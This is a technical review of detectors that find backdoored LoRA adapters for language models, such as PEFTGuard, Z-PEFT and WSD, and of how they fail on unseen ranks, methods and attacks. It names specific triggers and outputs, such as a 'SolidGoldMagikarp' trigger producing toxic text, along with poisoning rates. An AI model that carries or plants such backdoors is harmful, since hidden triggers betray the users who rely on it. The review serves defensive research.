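Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a set of 13,300 adapters (5,900 benign and 7,400 backdoored), to train and test PEFTGuard. The adapters cover 36 settings, each a combination of base model, dataset, attack, rank, target modules and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) method. The method is either LoRA or one of four LoRA variants.

Sun and colleagues made each benign adapter by fine-tuning the base model on a random subset of a dataset. They made the backdoored adapters the same way, but poisoned 5% of the examples. Most settings have 250 adapters of each kind, but eight settings used only to test other ranks have 50. They used 80% of the adapters for training and 20% for testing, so a typical test set has about 50 of each kind.

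| Dataset | Trigger | Attacker's output | Settings | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-backdoors-hard (instructions) | sentence mentioning "Manchester United" | toxic text | 23 | 8,300 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | RIPPLES, InsertSent, Syntactic, StyleBkd | "positive" | 5 | 1,750 |
| AG News (news topics) | the same four attacks | "World" | 4 | 1,250 |
| toxic-backdoors-alpaca (instructions) | the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" | toxic text | 1 | 500 |
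| SQuAD (questions about a text) | "no cross, no crown" | "idiot" | 1 | 500 |
| VQAv2 (questions about images) | "no cross, no crown" | "BOMB" | 1 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10 (image classification) | white square in a corner of the image | a chosen class | 1 | 500 |

The dataset toxic-backdoors-hard supplies 62% of the adapters. Every comparison between PEFT methods or between ranks uses it, as does nearly every comparison between base models. Its backdoors all respond to the same two words, although in several settings they succeed much less often than the backdoors in other datasets. Sun and colleagues assign five settings with unusual target modules to toxic-backdoors-alpaca in their text but to toxic-backdoors-hard in their inventory. If the text is right, toxic-backdoors-hard still supplies 5,800 adapters, far more than any other dataset.

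Most of the adapters in PADBench also share a base model, since 9,300 of them, or 70%, belong to Llama-2-7B. The other base models are Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, ChatGLM-6B-v2, Flan-T5-XL, RoBERTa-base and two models that process images. Each has 500 adapters from a single setting.

For Llama-2-7B, the four IMDB attack settings share one set of 250 benign adapters, and the four AG News settings share another. These eight settings therefore contain 500 different benign adapters instead of 2,000. If the benign IMDB adapters happen to be easy to recognize, all four IMDB results will be better.

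The backdoors in these eight settings work well and are hard to notice in use. On IMDB, the benign adapters have an average clean accuracy of 97.0%, and the backdoored ones between 96.0% and 97.3%, depending on the attack. The average attack success rate is between 94% and almost 100%. The AG News figures are similar.

The 7,400 backdoored adapters contain 13 combinations of trigger and output, counting RIPPLES's five rare words as one trigger. Each combination appears in hundreds or thousands of adapters.

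Another public collection covers Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Its adapters are either clean or backdoored to produce toxic text or refuse to answer. They change the query and value matrices, the MLP matrices, or all of these, at ranks 64, 128, 256 and 512. With five training runs for each combination, the collection has 360 adapters, of which 240 are backdoored. Unlike PADBench, it includes adapters that change MLP matrices, but its toxic adapters also come from toxic-backdoors-hard.

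### PEFTGuard: one classifier for each setting

PEFTGuard identified at least 98% of the test adapters correctly in every closed-world setting when it trained on the full training set. Sun and colleagues report these averages over three trainings:

| Adapters tested | Settings | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD and the two toxic datasets | 3 | 100% | 1.000 |
| AG News, four attacks | 4 | 98.3–100% | 0.996–1.000 |
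| IMDB, four attacks | 4 | 99.0–100% | 0.984–1.000 |
| QLoRA, DoRA, LoRA+ and AdaLoRA | 4 | 98.0–100% | 1.000 |
| Other target modules | 5 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Six other language models | 6 | 98.3–100% | 1.000 |
| Two models that process images | 2 | 99.3–99.7% | 1.000 |

The table covers 28 classifiers, one for each setting. The row for six other language models covers six of them, each trained and tested on adapters for a single model. A user would have to know which setting an adapter came from to choose the right classifier. The adapter's files normally show its base model, rank and target modules, but they may not show the training data, and an attacker would not disclose the attack. Pitzalis and colleagues raise this objection to specialized detectors, and it is one reason they train Z-PEFT on many settings at once.

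The classifiers' mistakes on DoRA adapters came from a misplaced threshold. Accuracy averaged 98%, with a reported standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points. With 100 test adapters, the three scores must have been 100%, 99% and 95% to fit both figures. The AUC was 1.000, so even the classifier that made five mistakes ranked practically every backdoored adapter above every benign one.

The Syntactic attack on IMDB shows the opposite pattern, with 99% accuracy in all three trainings but the lowest AUC in the table, 0.984. A test set of 50 benign and 50 backdoored adapters has 2,500 benign-backdoored pairs, and an AUC of 0.984 means that the benign adapter scores higher in about 40 of them. One backdoored adapter that scores lower than 40 of the benign ones would account for both figures. Lowering the threshold enough to flag it would also flag those 40 benign adapters.

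Sun and colleagues also tested PEFTGuard with less training data, using ordinary LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B from toxic-backdoors-hard. With 100 training adapters, half of them backdoored, accuracy was 97% and AUC was 0.995. With 200, accuracy reached 100%. The classifier also needed 40 adapters for validation, so the smaller experiment used 140 labelled adapters in all. Needing so few adapters makes PEFTGuard easier to set up for a known recipe. Its input has about a billion numbers, and a classifier can learn from so few examples only if backdoored and clean adapters differ strongly and consistently. But the experiment used one of the easiest datasets, and Sun and colleagues do not report the same test on AG News or IMDB, where the classifier made some errors even with the full training set.

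### Comparison with detectors that run the model

Sun and colleagues compared PEFTGuard with four older detectors that all run the suspect model. One test used RoBERTa-base adapters for sentiment classification with an InsertSent backdoor. The other used Llama-2-7B adapters for instruction following, from toxic-backdoors-hard. The table gives each detector's best result as accuracy and AUC.

| Detector | Method | Sentiment classification | Instruction following |
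|---|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | trains a text generator to produce possible triggers | 50%, 0.500 | not applicable |
| AttenTD | inserts candidate triggers and looks for abnormal attention | 50%, 0.606 | not applicable |
| PICCOLO | searches for words to which the model is unusually sensitive | 76%, 0.890 | not applicable |
| MNTD | sends learned queries and classifies the model's responses | 88%, 0.937 | 51%, 0.510 |
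| PEFTGuard | classifies the adapter's weights | 99%, 1.000 | 100%, 1.000 |

T-Miner and AttenTD did no better than guessing on sentiment classification. Sun and colleagues suggest that neither suits the test, because T-Miner was built for LSTMs, an older type of network, and AttenTD tries single words as triggers, while InsertSent uses a whole sentence. T-Miner, AttenTD and PICCOLO all work only on models that choose from a fixed set of labels, so Sun and colleagues could not apply them to a model that writes free text.

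MNTD is the fairest comparison because it also learns from labelled examples. Its failure on instruction following matters more than its good result on sentiment, since people use adapters largely for models that generate text. A sentiment classifier gives one of two answers, and a backdoor changes which. An instruction-following model can respond in many ways, and its responses to MNTD's few queries may have little to do with the trigger. PEFTGuard avoids this difficulty by examining the weights, which contain the backdoor whether or not an input activates it.

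The comparison still favours PEFTGuard in one respect, because its training set for the sentiment test included about 180 adapters with the same trigger sentence as the backdoored test adapters. PICCOLO searches each suspect model for a trigger, so it does not depend in the same way on earlier examples of the attack. The 23-point accuracy gap between the two applies to an attack that PEFTGuard was trained on, and could be quite different for a new one.

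### Z-PEFT: one classifier for 23 settings

In a harder closed-world test, Pitzalis and colleagues trained a single Z-PEFT classifier on Llama-2-7B adapters from 23 settings, covering five datasets, five PEFT methods and nine ranks from 8 to 2,048. They then tested it on new adapters from the same settings. Over the whole test set, it had an AUC of 0.9986, and an accuracy of 97.9% with a threshold based on the known number of backdoored adapters.

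The pooled AUC compares every backdoored adapter with every benign one, including pairs from different settings, so it can be low even when the AUC within each setting is high. For example, if benign rank-8 adapters scored higher than backdoored rank-256 adapters, the AUC within each rank could still be 1, but the pooled AUC would fall. A pooled AUC of 0.9986 means that the scores are on nearly the same scale across all 23 settings, so one threshold could work for all of them.

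Z-PEFT made no mistakes in 15 of the 23 settings. The errors were almost all on AG News and IMDB:

| Setting | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, InsertSent | 0.983 | 92% |
| AG News, RIPPLES | 0.999 | 98% |
| AG News, Syntactic | 0.987 | 94% |
| AG News, StyleBkd | 1.000 | 100% |
| IMDB, four attacks | 0.981–0.996 | 94–96% |
| SQuAD and toxic-backdoors-alpaca | 1.000 | 100% |
| toxic-backdoors-hard, rank 2,048 | 0.990 | 90% |
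| The other 12 toxic-backdoors-hard settings | 1.000 | 100% |

The 92% on AG News with InsertSent is stronger evidence of a weakness than the lower 90% at rank 2,048, because it represents eight errors in about 100 tested adapters. The rank 2,048 setting has only 100 adapters in total, so an 8:2 split leaves about ten benign and ten backdoored ones for testing, and 90% means two errors in 20. A single benign-backdoored pair in the wrong order, out of 100 such pairs, produces one missed backdoor and one false alarm, with an AUC of 0.99.

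The single classifier for all 23 settings does slightly worse on some attacks than classifiers trained on just one attack, but it can be used without knowing the attack in advance. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on one AG News attack at a time and tested it on the same attack, its AUC was between 0.998 and 1.000, about the same as PEFTGuard's. The single classifier had a lower AUC on InsertSent (0.983 versus 0.999) and Syntactic (0.987 versus 1.000).

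Z-PEFT also did well on other base models, with an AUC of 1.000 for Flan-T5-XL and Qwen1.5-7B, 0.998 for Llama-2-13B and 0.991 for RoBERTa-base. As with PEFTGuard, the training set in each test included adapters for the same base model as the test adapters.

### WSD: perfect scores on single-layer adapters

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made their own benchmark for WSD's three model families. Besides the 500 calibration adapters, each family has 50 benign and 50 backdoored test adapters, which used different random seeds. WSD classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

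The earlier version of the paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, describes the benchmark for Llama-3.2-3B. The benign adapters come from eight datasets of instructions, math problems, science questions, code and other language tasks, a wider range than PADBench has for any one model. Half the backdoored adapters respond to a rare token and half to a phrase or pattern, and the poisoning rate is 1%, 3% or 5%.

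An earlier version, which used five numbers per adapter, classified 97 of 100 test adapters correctly, with one false alarm and two missed backdoors. The current version uses 20 numbers per adapter and makes no errors. The extra numbers may explain the improvement, but a difference of three adapters is small enough to be luck.

The benchmark's design limits what the perfect scores show. Its adapters change only layer 21, so the task and the backdoor both have to fit into four matrices, all of which WSD reads. Benign and backdoored adapters also separated much better at this layer than at layer 9, so a similar benchmark at layer 9 would probably have given worse results.

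The other limit is that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe the backdoored adapters by trigger and poisoning rate but do not state which tasks they were for. If the backdoored adapters came from a different mix of tasks than the benign ones, the classifier could have separated the two groups partly by task. PADBench avoids this problem within each setting because its benign and backdoored adapters come from the same dataset.

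Pitzalis and colleagues tested the five-number form of WSD on PADBench's AG News adapters. Even when they trained and tested it on the same attack, its AUC was only 0.452 for RIPPLES, 0.413 for Syntactic and 0.640 for StyleBkd. With 50 adapters in each group, a classifier that guesses would usually score between about 0.39 and 0.61, so only the StyleBkd result is better than chance, and only slightly. WSD read only one of the 32 layers that these adapters change. These results show that a detector that scores 97% in a closed-world test on one collection can fail the same kind of test on another.

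### What no errors in 50 adapters can show

A perfect score on a small test does not mean that the true error rate is zero. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share p of all benign adapters. If the test adapters are a random sample of them, the chance of no false alarm among 50 is

(1 − p)⁵⁰

For p = 1%, this is 61%, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would usually get a perfect score. For p = 5%, it is still 8%. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance drops to 5%:

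p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

A perfect result on 50 benign adapters is thus compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The bound falls slowly as the test set grows:

| Benign adapters tested without a false alarm | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

By the same calculation, WSD's true miss rate could be as high as 5.8% for each family, since it found all 50 backdoored adapters in each. The abstract of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* gives a false-positive rate of less than 2%, but one false alarm in 50 is exactly 2%, and the upper bound in that case is 9.1%. On a public hub, where most adapters are presumably benign, whether the false-positive rate is 0.1% or 6% would determine whether the detector is usable.

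Combining the tests of WSD's three families gives 150 benign adapters with no false alarms, which puts an upper bound of 2.0% on the false-alarm rate. But each family has its own classifier, so this bound applies to the average of the three and not to any one of them. Training PEFTGuard three times shows how much the result depends on chance in training the classifier, but it does not add adapters to the test set.

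Sun and colleagues report accuracy and AUC, but not the separate rates of false alarms and missed backdoors that someone screening a hub would need. An accuracy of 99% could come from a 2% false-alarm rate with no misses, or from a 2% miss rate with no false alarms.

### Why 50 adapters from one recipe count for fewer

The bound of 5.8% assumes that the 50 test adapters are a random sample of the benign adapters the detector will be used on. Adapters on a hub come from many people, who choose different data, ranks, learning rates and training lengths. In a closed-world test, nearly all of these choices are fixed. The adapters differ in their random seeds and sometimes in the subset of the data used for training. The seed determines the starting values of the matrix A and the order of the training examples.

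Random subsets of one dataset are also similar. If each adapter trained on 10,000 reviews from a pool of 25,000, any two adapters would share about 4,000 reviews, even when one is used to train the classifier and the other to test it. The backdoored adapters in a PADBench setting are even more alike, because they share an attack and a target output, and often the exact trigger.

Suppose people on a hub use 100 recipes equally often, and a detector wrongly flags every benign adapter from 20 of them and none from the other 80. Its false-alarm rate on the hub is 20%. A researcher who picks one of the other 80 recipes and makes 50 benign adapters with it will see no false alarms, and would see none with 5,000 either. Training more adapters with different seeds only measures more precisely how the detector handles that one recipe.

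Survey statisticians describe the problem with an effective sample size. If n adapters come from one recipe, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent adapters, where ρ measures how strongly the detector's results agree within a recipe. At ρ = 0 the recipe makes no difference, and 50 adapters count as 50. At ρ = 0.1 they count as about 8, and at ρ = 1 they count as one.

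None of the three detectors' papers estimates ρ, but Z-PEFT's errors suggest that it is above zero. Across 23 settings, the classifier made about eight errors on AG News with InsertSent and none in 15 others, whereas errors that were equally likely in every setting would be spread more evenly. Testing only on toxic-backdoors-hard at rank 256 would have given an accuracy of 100%, and testing only on AG News with InsertSent would have given 92%.

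The same caution applies to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, which found near-perfect separation among adapters trained with several seeds, because all of them were versions of one prompt-injection classifier based on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. WSD's benign adapters are more varied. In the Llama-3.2-3B benchmark, the 50 used for testing came from four datasets, so they provide as much evidence as between four and 50 independent adapters would. In the worst case, where every adapter from one dataset gets the same result, success on all four datasets would be compatible with failure on up to 53% of datasets.

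A more informative test would use more recipes and fewer adapters from each. To show with 95% confidence that a detector works on at least 95% of recipes, a researcher would need to test it on 59 recipes chosen at random from those in use and find no failures. PADBench has 36 settings, chosen for systematic comparison and not as a sample of what people upload.

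## Transfer to other ranks, PEFT methods and target modules

Adapters for the same base model vary in rank, PEFT method and target modules. A defender therefore needs either a separate classifier for each kind of adapter or a detector that works on kinds absent from its training set. Using a trained classifier on a new kind of adapter without retraining it is called zero-shot transfer. The tests of PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT in this section change one property of the adapter and keep the base model and the attack the same. They use Llama-2-7B adapters from toxic-backdoors-hard, so the results cover only one attack, which is easy to detect.

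### Ranks from 8 to 2,048

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on rank-256 adapters and tested it on eight other ranks. Pitzalis and colleagues left out one rank at a time, trained Z-PEFT on the remaining eight, and tested it on the missing one.

| Rank tested | PEFTGuard accuracy | PEFTGuard AUC | Z-PEFT accuracy | Z-PEFT AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.7% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |
| 16 | 100% | 1.000 | 98.0% | 0.999 |
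| 32 | 99.3% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |
| 64 | 100% | 1.000 | 98.0% | 1.000 |
| 128 | 98.7% | 0.998 | 98.0% | 0.981 |
| 256 | 100% (training rank) | 1.000 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| 512 | 99.0% | 0.999 | 98.0% | 1.000 |
| 1,024 | 98.7% | 0.995 | 100% | 1.000 |
| 2,048 | 96.0% | 0.995 | 92.0% | 0.960 |

Z-PEFT's figures for rank 256 come from 500 adapters and all its others from about 100, so 98% accuracy usually means two errors. Its lower AUC at rank 128 comes from at most two badly misranked adapters: one missed backdoor and one false alarm.

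PEFTGuard performed well at low ranks, even though the backdoors there were weaker. The average attack success rate was 58.5% at rank 8, compared with 92.6% at rank 256. PEFTGuard's accuracy was lowest at rank 2,048, where the three trained classifiers scored 94%, 96% and 98%.

Z-PEFT also did worst at rank 2,048, with four missed backdoors and four false alarms. This may be because adapters of that rank are harder to classify, rather than because the classifier failed to transfer. In the closed-world test, where the training set included rank 2,048, Z-PEFT still made two errors in about 20 adapters of that rank. The number of singular values per head doesn't explain the difficulty, because it stops growing at rank 128.

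PEFTGuard had the harder task because it trained on a single rank. Z-PEFT trained on eight, and in seven of its nine tests these included ranks both above and below the one tested. Only the tests at ranks 8 and 2,048 fell outside the range of its training ranks.

A change of rank can also shift the scores of all adapters together, which preserves their order but makes the original threshold wrong. For example, the simple norm-based detector in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* ordered adapters correctly at ranks 8, 16 and 32 but needed a different threshold for each. Z-PEFT's accuracy would not reveal such a shift, because Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold from the known number of backdoored adapters. PEFTGuard does not adjust its threshold this way, so its results show that the threshold transferred as well as the ordering.

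### An unseen rank with a more varied training set

Z-PEFT did much worse on an unseen rank when its training set also covered other datasets and attacks. Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on adapters from AG News, IMDB, SQuAD and the two toxic datasets, with several PEFT methods and ranks, and tested it on the rank-256 adapters from toxic-backdoors-hard. They say the training set included this attack only at other ranks. The AUC was 0.887 and the accuracy 83.2%, with 42 missed backdoors and 42 false alarms among 500 adapters. The classifier trained only on toxic-backdoors-hard had made one error of each kind on the same number of adapters.

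A classifier trained on a similar mixture that included these rank-256 adapters made no errors on new ones, so the rank itself was not the problem. Z-PEFT performed well with either a varied training set or a missing rank, but much less well with both. This may be because a single set of classifier weights has to suit all the datasets and attacks, and the compromise fits the missing rank less well. Someone screening a hub would want a varied training set, so the AUC of 0.887 is probably a better guide to practical use than the near-perfect figures in the table.

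### WSD: layer and rank

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues studied how rank affects WSD's signal, but they did not test transfer. They trained adapters at three ranks and several layers, and measured how well the benign and backdoored adapters separated in each combination. At layer 21, the separability score was 0.61 for rank 8, 0.79 for rank 16 and 0.75 for rank 32. The choice of layer mattered more than the rank. At rank 16, the score was 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21, a difference about four times as large as the largest difference between ranks at layer 21.

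The score is an average of four measures:

- the AUC of a probe, which is a simple classifier used for measurement
- the probe's accuracy
- the symmetric KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are
- a spectral measure based on the weight updates

Because the score is relative, it can be low even when the probe separates the adapters well. For example, if the probe's AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across combinations, an AUC of 0.80 would score 0, although it is far better than guessing. A score of 0.07 therefore means that layer 9 was among the worst combinations tested, but the adapters there may still be well separated.

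These scores show that backdoors leave a signal at all three ranks, at least at layer 21, but not that the signal looks the same at each rank. Testing transfer would require fitting WSD's averages, weights and threshold on rank-16 adapters and then applying them unchanged at rank 8 or 32. The averages might not transfer, because concentration and entropy depend on rank even in benign adapters. The sweep also covers only a fourfold range of ranks, compared with a 256-fold range for PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT.

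### LoRA variants

To test transfer across PEFT methods, Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on four variants. Pitzalis and colleagues held out one method at a time and trained Z-PEFT on the others.

| Method tested | Rank | PEFTGuard accuracy | PEFTGuard AUC | Z-PEFT accuracy | Z-PEFT AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 256 | 100% (training method) | 1.000 | 97.2% | 0.996 |
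| QLoRA | 256 | 100% | 1.000 | 97.2% | 0.992 |
| DoRA | 256 | 99.3% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |
| LoRA+ | 8 | 99.0% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |
| AdaLoRA | 8 | 50.0% | 0.000 | 28.8% | 0.263 |

Both detectors transferred almost perfectly to every method except AdaLoRA. Transfer to QLoRA and LoRA+ is not very surprising, since both produce an ordinary pair of matrices A and B. For PEFTGuard, the LoRA+ test was harder than a change of method alone because the rank also fell from 256 to 8.

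DoRA is a stronger test because each DoRA adapter includes magnitudes that lie outside the product BA. The detectors evidently worked without them. PEFTGuard scored slightly higher on DoRA after training on LoRA (99.3%) than after training on DoRA itself (98.0%), so the change of method does not appear to have reduced accuracy.

### AdaLoRA: scores in reverse order

PEFTGuard's AUC of 0.000 means that every backdoored adapter scored below every benign one. The classifier detected a consistent difference between the two groups but scored them in the wrong direction. Even with only 50 adapters of each kind, random scores would produce that order about once in 10²⁹ tries, so the 50% accuracy on equal numbers of benign and backdoored adapters was not the result of guessing.

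The two figures together imply that PEFTGuard must have given all the AdaLoRA adapters the same verdict, though Sun and colleagues do not report which one. Suppose two backdoored adapters score 0.01 and 0.02 and two benign ones score 0.03 and 0.04. A threshold of 0.5 flags none of them and a threshold below 0.01 flags all four, so either gives an accuracy of 50%. A threshold between 0.01 and 0.04 gives a lower accuracy, which falls to 0% if the threshold is between 0.02 and 0.03.

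Z-PEFT's ranking was only partly reversed, with an AUC of 0.263. Of the 250 adapters it flagged, 72 were backdoored, compared with about 125 expected from random selection. This is worse than having no detector, because a user who trusted the scores would tend to choose backdoored adapters over benign ones.

Classifiers can learn to classify AdaLoRA adapters accurately. PEFTGuard scored 100% when it trained on them, and so did the Z-PEFT classifier that trained on 23 settings including AdaLoRA. The Z-PEFT result shows that one set of classifier weights can rank both LoRA and AdaLoRA adapters correctly, but the classifier needs AdaLoRA examples in training to learn those weights.

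### Why the defender can't just reverse the scores

An adapter's files normally show its PEFT method, so a defender could in principle reverse the scores of all AdaLoRA adapters. But the defender would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to discover that the scores were in the wrong order, and adding those adapters to the training set solves the problem more reliably.

The problem is harder for an untested PEFT method. The classifier's scores may fall into two clear groups, but without labels it is impossible to tell which group is backdoored, and so whether the AUC is 1 or 0.

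Reversing the scores would not correct the threshold either. In the example above, subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.99 and 0.98 for the backdoored adapters and 0.97 and 0.96 for the benign ones. The order is right, but a threshold of 0.5 flags all four, so accuracy is still 50%. Reversal would also raise Z-PEFT's AUC only to 0.737, well below its results on the other methods. The order might not be reversed for AdaLoRA adapters with another rank or task, since these tests used only one of each.

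### Possible explanations for the reversal

Both research groups point to the way AdaLoRA adjusts rank during training. Sun and colleagues suggest that this may make the backdoor enter the weights in a different pattern than with LoRA's fixed rank. Pitzalis and colleagues suggest that it gives the adapters different spectral characteristics. AdaLoRA can remove directions with low importance scores. If it removed five of eight equally strong directions, the stable rank would fall from 8 to 3 whether or not the adapter had a backdoor.

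This could explain why AdaLoRA adapters differ from those a classifier was trained on, but to reverse the ranking, AdaLoRA must affect benign and backdoored adapters differently. For example, backdoored LoRA updates might be concentrated in fewer directions than benign ones, while AdaLoRA might keep more directions when the training data contain both a task and a backdoor. Neither research group tested such an explanation. One test would be to train AdaLoRA adapters with rank adjustment switched off and check whether the ranking is still reversed.

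Feature attribution gives some indirect support for the idea that AdaLoRA adapters have unusual singular values. When the training set includes AdaLoRA, Z-PEFT relies mainly on stable rank to classify those adapters, but more on concentration and kurtosis for the RIPPLES attack. This doesn't show what makes the singular values unusual.

Low rank alone cannot explain the failures on AdaLoRA. The AdaLoRA adapters in PADBench have rank 8, but both detectors succeeded on PADBench's LoRA+ adapters and on ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank. Z-PEFT's features take AdaLoRA's third matrix into account, so ignoring that matrix cannot explain Z-PEFT's failure either. Another possible factor is that the AdaLoRA backdoors in PADBench rarely work.

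### Target modules

There appears to be no published test of a detector on adapters whose target modules differ from those it was trained on. The closest evidence is from Sun and colleagues, who tested PEFTGuard on six sets of target modules: q alone, k alone, v alone, q with k, q with v, and all four attention matrices. They used rank 512 for one matrix, 256 for two and 128 for four, so that every adapter had the same number of trainable parameters, about 134 million. Accuracy was 100% and AUC was 1.000 for all six sets.

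However, each set had its own classifier. The results therefore show that a backdoor leaves a detectable trace in each set, even one with a single type of matrix, but not that the trace is similar across sets. It is also unclear which attack the test covers, because Sun and colleagues name one toxic dataset for these adapters in the text and another in the appendix. PEFTGuard scored 100% on both datasets in other tests, so the discrepancy doesn't make the result less plausible.

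Some transfer tests would need no new adapters and no change to PEFTGuard. Adapters that change only q, only k or only v all produce a 32 × 4,096 × 4,096 array, so a classifier trained on one type could be tested on the others. Adapters that change q and k also produce arrays of the same size as those that change q and v. In each test, the classifier would see weights from at least one matrix it wasn't trained on. It might well fail, but the result would show whether backdoors look alike across attention matrices.

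Pitzalis and colleagues tested Z-PEFT only on q and v, and say they did not test other attention matrices or the MLP matrices. They explain that PADBench provides only q and v weights, although Sun and colleagues' inventory also lists 1,500 adapters that change k or o. None of those adapters changes an MLP matrix. This gap is significant because *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* traced its backdoor mainly to the MLP matrices.

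A mismatch in target modules can cause trouble when an adapter lacks a matrix that the detector expects, because the defender has to fill in the missing values. Zeros are a natural choice, since the adapter leaves that matrix unchanged, but they may be far from the values the classifier was trained on. Suppose the norm of the update to the value matrix averages 2 in the training set, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A norm of 0 then becomes −20 after standardization and could outweigh all the other features.

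If an adapter has extra matrices, the detector can ignore them and read only those it was trained on. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) takes this approach to identify image-generator adapters that produce child sexual abuse material. Its detector predicts what subject an adapter has learned to draw, not whether it has a backdoor, and reads only the cross-attention layers that all the adapters in the paper's collection share.

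This approach would miss a backdoor confined to the ignored matrices. When training also changes the k, o and MLP matrices, they hold part of what the adapter learns, so the q and v updates may be smaller or less distinctive than in an adapter that changes only q and v. The detector would still produce a score, with no warning that the adapter differed from those in its training set.

Researchers could measure this effect with the public collection of 360 adapters mentioned earlier. For each of its two base models, it has 60 adapters that change q and v, 60 that change the MLP matrices and 60 that change both. Researchers could train a detector on the first group and test it on the q and v updates from the third. Any loss of accuracy would show how much changing the MLP matrices as well affects detection.

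## Transfer to attacks absent from training

An attacker can choose any trigger and has no reason to choose one used to train the detector. Researchers therefore train detectors on some attacks and test them on another. Nearly all published tests of this kind use PADBench's rank-256 Llama-2-7B adapters for AG News, which cover four attacks: RIPPLES (triggered by rare words), InsertSent (a fixed sentence), Syntactic (a sentence structure) and StyleBkd (a biblical style).

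The four attacks differ only in their trigger. All of them poison 5% of the training examples and make the model answer "World", and Sun and colleagues compare each with the same 250 benign adapters. Moving from one attack to another therefore changes only the backdoored adapters.

### PEFTGuard trained on one attack

Sun and colleagues trained a PEFTGuard classifier on each attack and tested it on all four. Each cell gives accuracy and AUC, averaged over three trainings:

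| Trained on | Tested on InsertSent | Tested on RIPPLES | Tested on Syntactic | Tested on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 98%, 0.996 | 54%, 0.851 | 54%, 0.892 | 64%, 0.965 |
| RIPPLES | 50%, 0.670 | 100%, 1.000 | 50%, 0.722 | 50%, 0.662 |
| Syntactic | 61%, 0.845 | 57%, 0.828 | 99%, 0.998 | 95%, 0.986 |
| StyleBkd | 50%, 0.718 | 50%, 0.795 | 50%, 0.849 | 100%, 1.000 |

On an unseen attack, accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was the classifier trained on Syntactic, which reached 95% on StyleBkd. Both attacks rewrite whole sentences, which might explain the 95%, but the classifier trained on StyleBkd scored only 50% on Syntactic.

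The AUCs are much better than the accuracies. They average 0.815 over the 12 cases, and none is below 0.66. The classifier trained on InsertSent ranked a StyleBkd adapter above a benign one 96.5% of the time, but its accuracy on StyleBkd was 64% because its threshold was in the wrong place.

The shared benign adapters show which way the threshold was wrong. A classifier that recognizes benign AG News adapters in its own closed-world test should still recognize them when the attack changes. If it raises no false alarms, then on equal numbers of benign and backdoored adapters

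accuracy = (1 + share of backdoored adapters flagged) / 2

An accuracy of 50% then means that the classifier flagged no backdoored adapters, 54% means that it flagged about 9% of them, and 64% means about 29%. The unseen backdoored adapters probably scored higher than most benign ones but still too low to be flagged. This is the worse kind of error for a user, because the detector labels a backdoored adapter as clean.

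The norm-based detector in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* failed in a similar way across ranks. With the threshold set at rank 16, it flagged none of the six rank-8 adapters and all six rank-32 adapters. Its accuracy was therefore 50% at each rank, even though it scored every backdoored adapter above every benign one of the same rank. Changing the rank also shifts the benign scores, so it can cause either missed backdoors or false alarms. In the AG News tests the benign adapters stay the same, so missed backdoors are the likely error.

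A defender could try to fix this without knowing the new attack by setting the threshold from benign adapters alone. For example, a threshold that 5% of known benign adapters exceed would give a false-alarm rate of about 5% on similar adapters, whatever the attack. The share of backdoors it caught would depend on how much the scores of benign and backdoored adapters overlap. Sun and colleagues do not report this test, and instead changed the training.

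### Contrastive training and averaged networks

Their remedy has three parts: training on three attacks at once, a contrastive loss, and averaging three networks into one.

Ordinary training on three attacks only requires the network to give the right label. It could do that by learning three separate rules, one for each attack, none of which need apply to a fourth. A contrastive loss also affects how the network represents each adapter internally, as a list of numbers z. In the standard supervised version, the loss for adapter i is

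Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/t) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/t) ]

P(i) is the set of other adapters in the batch with the same label as i. The index p runs over that set, and a runs over every adapter in the batch except i. The product zᵢ·zₚ measures how similar the representations of i and p are, and the constant t controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose a batch contains two benign adapters and two backdoored ones, one using RIPPLES and the other StyleBkd. If t is 1 and the RIPPLES adapter has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the other three, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If the RIPPLES adapter's similarity to the StyleBkd adapter rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.64. Training therefore encourages the network to use features that the two attacks share, which are the features most likely to appear in a fourth attack.

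Averaging the parameters of three networks produces a single network, whereas an ensemble runs all three and averages their predictions. Parameter averaging usually works only if the networks are similar enough that a given parameter has the same role in each.

Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure four times, leaving out a different attack each time:

| Attack left out | Accuracy on the three training attacks | Accuracy on the attack left out | AUC on the attack left out |
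|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 93% | 93% | 0.922 |
| RIPPLES | 94% | 90% | 0.946 |
| Syntactic | 100% | 91% | 0.993 |
| StyleBkd | 95% | 95% | 0.989 |

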